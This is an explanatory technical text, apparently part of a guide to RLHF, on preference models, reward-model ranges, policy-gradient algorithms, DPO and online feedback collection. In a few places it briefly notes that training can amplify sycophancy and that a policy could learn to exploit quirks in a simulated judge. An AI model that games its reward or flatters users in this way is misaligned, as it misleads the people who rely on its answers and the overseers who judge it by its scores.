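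Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that scores fitted to pooled comparisons still rank options by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently. Ordinary differences in taste may roughly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because income affects the two answers in opposite directions.

### How much value pooling can lose

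Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the highest average value that any allowed policy could give users, divided by the average value that the trained policy gives them. Each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more closely choices follow values. If each user gives only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

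(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is about 2.5. Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. At β = 5, every comparison between two responses then splits evenly, so the data can't show which response is special. Yet its average value is 0.025, compared with just under 0.01 for the others. The ratio is large, but the difference is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

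Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large. With such a limit it can be far worse. Suppose that β is 5 and that almost every comparison in the data includes a popular response *c*, which the reference policy almost never writes. The limit keeps the policy from writing *c* much more often, so it can only choose between *a* and *b*:

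| Response | Value to 97% of users | Value to the other 3% | Average value | Wins against *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

The fitted scores reflect how each response does against *c*, so *b* gets the higher score and the RLHF policy produces it almost every time. But *a* is worth more than six times as much to users on average, and they would prefer it to *b* 71% of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that in cases like this the loss in average value can grow exponentially with β.

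Nash learning would compare *a* with *b* directly and choose *a* if its preference model is right about that pair. It may not be, since raters in the example hardly ever see the two together. The result also depends on comparison data that differs greatly from what the reference policy writes. The researchers left open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, a case closer to the usual advice to collect comparisons on the model's own responses.

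### Scoring a response with a range instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest keeping the reward model but having it predict a range of possible scores for each response. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the response or may have judged it by different standards.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators picked the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

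| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged near the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range helped only when the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises responses that look good by one standard and terrible by another. The experiment tested which responses the reward models scored higher, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on those models would behave.

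### Judging a clip by its rewards or by the quality of play

For games and robots, the reward model usually treats a clip's score as the sum of the rewards in it. This leaves out how good the situation was at the start and at the end. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state *s* onwards. In a task without chance events,

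regret = *V*\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + *V*\*(end))

The difference in regret then takes the place of the difference in summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a vehicle loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, which is five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and the other shows it taking two steps away.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | *V*\*(end) | Regret |
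|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

If people judge by summed reward, they are equally likely to choose either vehicle, but if they judge by regret, 98% choose the one that heads for its goal.

The two models can also favour opposite clips. Knox's group describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher sum because it hasn't lost any reward yet, but the second was driven better. When chance is involved, the full version of regret leaves out luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

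To find out what people do, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game about a delivery van on a grid, including the points for each event. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences slightly better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. At those losses, the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward.

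The choice of preference model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 training preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs it did worse than random driving.

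### Changing the question instead of the model

A developer can also try to get raters to choose the way the formula assumes. For example, the 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip should push people towards comparing clips by summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several such interventions on the delivery game.

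Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret moved their answers towards whichever number they saw. Teaching them to work out the number themselves had the same effect. Changing only the question had less influence. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. One reason may be that people without special instructions already leaned towards regret. Each of these groups had only nine people, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

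When people's answers matched the formula more closely, the resulting reward model wasn't always better. People trained to use summed reward did so more consistently, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to information that comparisons of sums can't provide, such as whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step, which matters in a game that can end early. Training people to use regret improved the learned rewards, but people found it tiring and didn't carry the habit over to a different game.

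### Why a single score is still the usual choice

Comparisons between language model responses avoid much of the problem with clips, because complete responses to the same prompt start from the same point and nothing comes after them. Knox and colleagues show that summed reward and regret give identical predictions for two such responses when chance plays no part. The difference between summed reward and regret could matter again for models that work through many steps, because a rater may see only part of the task.

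A single score also takes less computation. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 runs of a reward model, while there are 120 pairs to compare. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* uses comparisons whose number grows with the square of the number of responses, and then has to solve the game. A score also works with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Regret is harder to compute because it depends on the best possible play, which changes whenever the reward model does. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the whole task again after each update by estimating the best play from a set of policies prepared in advance. Their model also assumes that raters recognise good play when they see it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) offers a less demanding option, which adds the rater's estimate of the final state's value to the summed reward. The method in *SP3O* relies on a similar assumption.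 The developer then has to separate what raters want from what they expect to happen next.

The game approach helps least when people broadly agree, because its equilibrium is then close to the option with the highest score. It may also need less computation in such cases, since the training methods in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) converge faster the more closely a single score fits people's preferences.

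Developers can check for hidden context before deciding whether to replace the single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues used their score ranges to estimate how much of the variation in value comes from the responses themselves. In one version of their model, the share was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

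## Step four: training the policy on the learned reward

Once the reward model can score any behaviour, the remaining problem is an ordinary reinforcement-learning one.

### Making good actions more likely

If the score changed smoothly with the policy's weights, training could simply follow the slope. But the policy makes a random choice between its weights and the score, such as a joystick move or the next word, and there is no slope to follow through a choice. Policy-gradient methods get round this by letting the policy act and then changing the probability of whatever it did. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, reduces them all to one formula:

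change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The gradient ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. Ψ measures how well the action turned out. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely and a negative Ψ makes it less likely, with a stronger effect when Ψ is larger in magnitude.

The simplest choice for Ψ is the total reward, but this makes training noisy. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward, so two equally likely responses might score 10 and 11, or −1 and 0. With scores of 10 and 11, training raises the probability of whichever response it samples, even the worse one, and the better one becomes the more likely one only over many samples. Subtracting the average score gives −0.5 and +0.5 in both cases, and every sample then shifts the probabilities in the right direction.

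The amount subtracted is called the baseline, and the remainder is the advantage, which measures how far the reward exceeded expectations. A baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so training can't make every action more likely at once. Most algorithms in use differ in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update.

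### The 2017 choices

Christiano and colleagues could have used any standard algorithm if the reward had been fixed, but their reward model kept learning while the policy trained. They therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with changing rewards. These methods also learn from recent behaviour, which the current reward model has scored. A method that replays stored experience would have to rescore it after every change to the reward model or learn from outdated rewards.

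For Atari, the team used advantage actor-critic (A2C). A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation, and its prediction is the baseline. Sixteen copies of the game ran in parallel, and the team updated the policy after every five steps. For the robots, the team used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy's behaviour. This helps because data from the old policy is a poor guide to a very different one.

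The team normalised the reward model's output in step three, so they could keep standard settings for both algorithms. They adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for choosing actions more randomly.

TRPO normally relies on its limit on policy updates to keep the policy exploring. That may not be enough when the reward changes, since a policy that has settled on one way of moving will rarely try alternatives that a later reward model would score higher. The team therefore used an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, with a weight of 0.01 for every robot task except the swimmer, where the weight was 0.001.

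### Keeping a language model close to its starting point

The Atari policies started out playing at random, so they had nothing to lose. A language model can already write well before this step, and careless training can ruin it. Developers therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually the model after supervised training on good responses:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

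The KL divergence is the average of log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] over the responses the policy generates. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to generate some response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points of reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may give the same high-scoring answer every time.

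The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten as

E[*r* − β log(π / π_ref)] = −β E[log(π / (π_ref e^(*r*/β)))]

The quantity π_ref e^(*r*/β) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum *Z* gives one that does:

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

The objective is then β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy has no effect on *Z*. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

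Suppose there are only three possible responses. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model assigns them rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the unnormalised values are 0.5, 0.3e = 0.82 and 0.2e² = 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives the second row below.

| Penalty strength | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
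| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| β close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

As the policy moves away from the reference policy, each additional point of average reward adds more to the KL divergence. The first 0.65 points add 0.32, while the last 0.24 points add 0.69. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

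Shapira and colleagues used this formula to work out how training amplifies sycophancy, but their β is the strength of training and corresponds to 1/β here.

Nobody can compute *Z* for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Training therefore has to approach π\* by sampling responses and adjusting their probabilities, as the policy-gradient algorithms do.

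### PPO and its simpler successors

Most early efforts to reproduce ChatGPT's RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs four networks: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the policy as the reference, and a value network. The value network is usually another large language model, and it learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. If its prediction drops from 1.2 to 0.7 after a certain word, that word has an advantage of about −0.5. PPO can therefore make individual words more or less likely, even though the reward model scores only the complete response.

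Generating text is slow, so PPO usually takes between one and four update steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. With *A* for the advantage, it maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

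where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2 and a token whose probability was 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the push stops once the probability passes 0.12, and if its advantage is negative, the push stops below 0.08. A token that has moved in the wrong direction still gets the full push back. Clipping limits how far the policy can drift on one batch of data, whereas the KL penalty limits how far it drifts over the whole run.

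REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses neither a value network nor clipping. A version called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) generates several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as each response's baseline. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the update unbiased.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, also does without the value network but keeps PPO's clipping. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here are the advantages that the two methods would give to four responses:

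| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 1 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

With a learned reward, the division can turn noise into full-sized updates. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05 would get the same GRPO advantages as those in the table, even though the differences between them may be pure noise in the reward model. The division is more useful when a program marks each answer right or wrong, because a rare success on a hard problem then counts for more. If one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of 2.6, compared with 1.0 for each right answer when four are right. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which reduces those advantages to 0.875 and 0.5. Lambert notes that this may waste the learning signal from rare successes.

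Without a value network, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a useless detour in a good answer gets as much credit as the key step. The standard version of GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so each token in a bad answer of 1,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in an equally bad answer of 100 tokens. This can teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a fixed length instead.

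Two later methods change the clipping. In PPO and GRPO, a token whose ratio passes the limit stops contributing to the updates from that batch. This affects rare tokens most, because a token with a probability of 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012. Such a token may start an important step in the reasoning. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits the token's weight but still lets it contribute. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios, which varies less than the individual ratios.

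| Method | Networks besides the policy | Baseline | Limit on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model, reference policy, value network | Value network's prediction at each token | Clips each token's ratio |
| RLOO | Reward model, reference policy | Average of the other responses | None |
| GRPO | Reward model, reference policy | Group average | Clips each token's ratio |
| GSPO | Reward model, reference policy | Group average | Clips one ratio per response |
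| CISPO | Reward model, reference policy | Group average | Caps each token's weight |

All of these methods are in use in 2026. Lambert wrote in November 2026 that GRPO is particularly popular for training models to reason, while GSPO and CISPO come from organisations that train very large models in which only part of the network handles each token. The ratios of individual tokens are erratic in such models. The developers of leading closed models don't publish their full methods, so it is hard to say which algorithm they use most.

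Many developers who train reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty. They often use verifiable rewards, such as rewards for matching a known answer or passing a unit test. These checks stay equally accurate when the policy starts writing differently, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty. That reason still applies to a reward model, which can become less accurate as the policy's writing changes.

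Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. These differences add up over thousands of tokens. Several open-source training tools therefore multiply each token's update by a second ratio, which compares the two programs' probabilities, and cap that ratio at a value such as 2.

### Best-of-n sampling

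Best-of-*n* sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. It draws *n* responses from the reference policy and gives the user the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of responses, as training would, so the new distribution also has a KL divergence from the reference policy.

To find it, rank each response by *u*, the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. For a random response, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, high values are more likely, and the density at *u* is *n* *u*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

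log *n* + (*n* − 1) × E[log *u*]

Under best-of-n, the average of log *u* is −1/*n*, so

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This gives a KL divergence of 0.19 for two responses, 1.84 for 16 and 3.86 for 128. The formula assumes that no two responses tie. If some do, it gives an upper limit. In the example with three possible responses, choosing the best of two gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, with an average reward of 1.11 and a KL divergence of 0.14.

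Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, best-of-n needs an impractical number of responses to move far from the reference policy. A KL divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 per prompt. Researchers can also use the formula to compare best-of-n fairly with reinforcement learning, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it in their study of over-optimisation.

Best-of-n is easy to set up and is a strong baseline, but the model must generate all *n* responses for every prompt. In a test on dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at around 128 responses. Rejection sampling avoids this repeated generation after training by teaching the policy to imitate the highest-scoring responses, typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more per prompt. Meta used it for its Llama 2 chat models.

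### Turning two steps into one

To do without a separate reward model, direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the formula for the best policy, π\*, and solves it for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

Read in this direction, the formula shows that the policy itself contains a reward function. A response has a high reward if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference policy is. Nobody can compute *Z*, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so *Z* cancels.

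The three-response example confirms this. With β = 1, the difference between the best and worst responses is

log(0.53 / 0.20) − log(0.18 / 0.50) ≈ 2

which matches their rewards of 2 and 0. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss from step three gives the loss for DPO, where *y*₊ is again the preferred response and *y*₋ the other:

−log σ(β log[π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*₋ | *x*)])

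This loss is easy to compute from the policy and the frozen reference policy. Steps three and four become a single round of supervised learning on the comparisons, during which the policy doesn't have to generate any text. A developer can also compute the reference probabilities once, store them, and keep only the policy in memory.

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The update's strength is proportional to the probability that the policy's built-in reward gives to the wrong ranking of the two. This probability is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical, and it falls as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause a model's writing to degenerate.

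The constant β still controls how far the policy moves. With β = 0.1, predicting the rater's choice with 90% confidence requires a difference of 22 between the two logarithms, which means multiplying the odds of one response over the other by more than three billion. If both responses have 100 tokens, changing each token's probability by about 12% is enough.

### What DPO gives up

A separate reward model can score responses that no rater has seen, including new responses from the policy and responses to new prompts. Basic DPO learns only from the responses in the dataset, which an older version of the policy or another model may have written. It doesn't sample responses from the current policy during training, so training doesn't reveal new faults in them.

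The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, which can grow while both become less likely. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the other to 0.01. The preferred response is now five times as likely as the other, so the loss has fallen, but a probability of 0.14 has moved to responses that nobody compared. Lambert describes this as a known pattern in DPO, called preference displacement, whose practical effect is still unclear.

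Researchers have proposed many variants. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) makes the policy less likely to overfit to noisy comparisons, and SimPO averages over tokens so that length matters less. Lambert considers the choice between them far less important than the starting model and the data.

### Whether a separate reward model helps

The original experiments favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

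It is unclear how much of this was due to doing without a reward model. When the task was writing positive film reviews, DPO beat PPO even when PPO had the true reward function, so PPO must have been worse at optimising the reward. Better-tuned PPO might have done better on the summaries as well.

Later comparisons mostly favor reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that several studies, some of which controlled for the data, found it slightly better than DPO and its variants. He still recommends that most people start with DPO, because it is simple and lets them test changes to their data quickly.

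The advantage of reinforcement learning is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. People add no further judgments when the reward model scores the policy's new responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.

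They then tested the two routes on summarization with Pythia language models. They used DPO for both to rule out differences between algorithms. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. The reward model had the same starting point as the offline policy and trained on the same human comparisons. After the same number of training steps, the online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

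Swamy and colleagues examined several possible explanations:

- The online version might stay closer to the reference policy. But both versions had the same penalty, and the gap remained.
- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, even if they add no information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the result.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training still improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons came from a single model.
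- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar responses. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining.

Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, anyone can check whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the route requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A reward model only has to learn to judge responses, while DPO has to learn to write them from the same comparisons, because its reward is calculated from the probability of every token. Reinforcement learning on a simple reward model narrows the search to policies that are good by some simple standard.

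If this is right, the online version should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. The advantage fell to about one percentage point. Next, they kept full-length summaries but changed the standard to ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge then has to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO slightly raised the score, so there was still room to improve.

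Both results fit the explanation, but they aren't conclusive. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for one method to beat another, and a reward model trained on ROUGE-L may have learned too little to be useful. All the experiments used small models and one kind of task. The theory predicts the gap will widen for longer tasks that require planning and disappear with unlimited comparisons. When the researchers varied the amount of data, the gap stayed roughly constant up to the full dataset.

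## Running the four steps together

Developers can run the four steps once each, in order, or let them overlap and repeat. The timing matters because step four changes the policy's behaviour, while the comparisons cover only what an earlier policy did. As training continues, the policy starts doing things that no rater has judged. The reward model still scores this behaviour, but it has no training data that would make those scores reliable.

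With offline collection, raters give all their comparisons before policy training starts. With periodic collection, they give comparisons in rounds, each time judging the newest policy's behavior. With online collection, they keep giving comparisons as the policy changes. Papers use these terms loosely, and many also call periodic collection "online".

### Endless rallies in Pong

To check their method, Christiano and colleagues tried offline collection in 2017, with all the comparisons coming from the beginning of training. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. The rallies then repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

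The researchers attributed this to the reward model having captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and seldom gets it past the opponent, so its clips presumably show a lot about losing points and little about winning them. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing is bad. Once the policy stops missing, that no longer helps it improve, and the reward model scores an endless rally about as high as anything else.

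This happened because the comparisons covered the wrong behaviour, not because raters made mistakes. A program answered them correctly using the game's real score. Offline collection also did poorly in other tasks, and the researchers concluded that people generally have to give feedback during training instead of all at once beforehand.

### The 2017 schedule

In the normal version of the method, three processes ran in parallel without waiting for one another. The first played the game and trained the policy, the second showed clips to the rater, and the third fitted the reward model to the rater's answers and sent the updated model to the first.

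For Atari, the researchers began with 500 comparisons of clips from a policy acting at random. They trained the reward model on these for 200 passes before the policy learned anything, since a policy that starts out with a meaningless reward may pick up habits it never loses. After that they lowered the rate of new comparisons roughly in proportion to

5,000,000 / (*T* + 5,000,000)

where *T* is the number of steps so far. The last column below shows how a smooth version of this schedule would spread the other 5,000 comparisons over a run of 50 million steps.

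| Steps so far | Labelling rate, relative to the start | Later comparisons already collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 million | 1/2 | about 1,450 |
| 20 million | 1/5 | about 3,360 |
| 45 million | 1/10 | about 4,800 |
| 50 million | 1/11 | 5,000 |

Asking for most of the comparisons early gives the policy a decent reward model to train on, but some have to come later to update the reward model for new behaviour. For the robots, 25% of the comparisons came from the random policy, and the rate of new comparisons then fell in proportion to 2,000,000 / (*T* + 2,000,000).

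The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would have enough influence. On the smooth schedule, the last of the original 500 comparisons would drop out after about 16 million steps, a third of the way through training. But a reward model that no longer trains on early behaviour may score it inaccurately if the policy returns to it.

Contractors didn't keep to the schedule very well. One departed from it while labelling the Hopper robot, and the robot's progress became irregular. A burst of answers covers only what the policy is doing at that moment. The researchers suggested this narrow coverage as one reason human answers often worked slightly less well than the program's on Atari.

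### Weekly rounds with a language model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. The Anthropic team had noticed that its reward models became less reliable at high scores and suspected that they had been trained on too few good responses. A policy trained to score well is a convenient source of such responses, so the team had crowdworkers compare responses from its newest policies.

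The helpfulness data came from three sources. The last column gives the final reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from each one.

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

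Accuracy falls from the top of the table to the bottom because good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. In each round, the team added the new comparisons to all the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. The 2017 method instead discarded old comparisons and kept training the same policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

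Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained without the weekly data. But the later assistants had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained two policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and the other on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

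This remains some of the better evidence for refreshing the data, because people both gave the comparisons and judged the results. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly policies, though, since a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling. The researchers also thought their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons better for an unrelated reason. Even with fresh data, the reward model wasn't fully reliable. When crowdworkers compared policies from different points in training, their ratings didn't match its predictions.

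### Updating after every 64 answers

A week is a long time in a training run. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested much shorter intervals at Google DeepMind. They started from a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters that had already had supervised training. They used 200,000 prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension, asked for one choice per prompt, and grouped the prompts into batches of 64. They compared four regimes:

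| Regime | Source of the responses | When the reward model and policy learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | From scratch after every 400 batches, on all choices so far |
| Online | The current policy | By a small adjustment after every batch |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with pairs chosen to reduce uncertainty | By a small adjustment after every batch |

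The choices all came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a probability of preferring one to the other, and drew the winner at random with that probability. The same simulator evaluated the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts, using its average probability of preferring their responses to the starting model's.

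**The policy update.** For a response *y* paired with *y*′, the policy's weights move along

(*p* − ½ + ε) ∇ log π(*y*) − β ∇ KL(anchor ‖ π)

Here *p* is the reward model's probability that *y* beats *y*′. The anchor is a running average of the policy's past weights and replaces the fixed reference policy from step four, so the policy can change a lot overall, but only gradually.

The researchers call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Suppose *p* is 0.8. Without the nudge, the better response gets a push of +0.3, and the worse response gets −0.3 when the algorithm processes the pair in reverse order. With ε at 0.05, an invented value, the pushes become +0.35 and −0.25.

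Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Saving an earlier version or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse policies than the nudge did. Preference displacement, the problem from step four in which both responses become less likely, may have caused the collapse. The nudge leaves a small net push towards whatever the policy has just written.

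The reward model also lets the policy train on more pairs than the simulator compares. After a batch of 64 choices, the policy trains on up to 256 pairs. It generates 16 responses to each prompt and trains on the pair the simulator compared, as well as the pair with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. It then generates 16 responses to each of 64 more prompts, with no choices from the simulator, and trains on two pairs per prompt, made from the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring responses.

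**The choice of questions.** The information-directed regime picks pairs by ensemble disagreement, as in step one, but its ensemble adds well under 5% to the parameter count. One large network processes the response, and 100 small heads on top of it each produce a score. Every head is the sum of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the choices. Where the choices make clear which response is better, the learning networks can compensate for the random ones, and the heads agree. Elsewhere, differences between the random networks still make the heads disagree. This may keep the ensemble's members from being too alike, as Gleave and Irving suspected theirs were.

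For each prompt, the system considers all 120 pairs among 16 responses and requests a comparison of the pair on which the heads disagree most. One prompt was to classify a remark about water in vegetables as positive or negative, without explanation. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

### What the DeepMind experiment found

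The information-directed regime needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. Periodic and plain online collection also beat offline collection, but The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that neither matched the information-directed regime.

It is harder to say how much each component contributed, because the paper shows the differences as curves and doesn't divide the tenfold gain among them. Still, some of the comparisons are informative:

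- When the researchers removed the reward model and updated the policy directly from the choices, their best result was somewhat better than offline training but well short of the online regime.
- The nudge was necessary for sustained progress at a full learning rate.
- Larger heads don't explain the benefit of choosing questions, because they didn't improve the other regimes.

Besides timing, the offline and online regimes differ in how they choose training pairs. The online policy trained on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline policy trained on random pairs, which may explain some of the gap between them.

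The use of a simulator matters more. A simulator responds immediately, doesn't tire and applies the same standard from the first batch to the last. It also scored the policy, so a policy that had learned to exploit one of its quirks would have scored higher for it. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its choices would be complex, like people's. That makes the result more believable, but somebody still has to repeat the experiment with human raters.

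The paper's most striking number is a thousandfold gain, with a million choices doing the work of a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each regime's results with the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)

where *n* is the number of choices and *a* and *b* are constants. A larger *b* means faster progress. If the information-directed regime has the larger *b*, its advantage keeps growing as *n* does.

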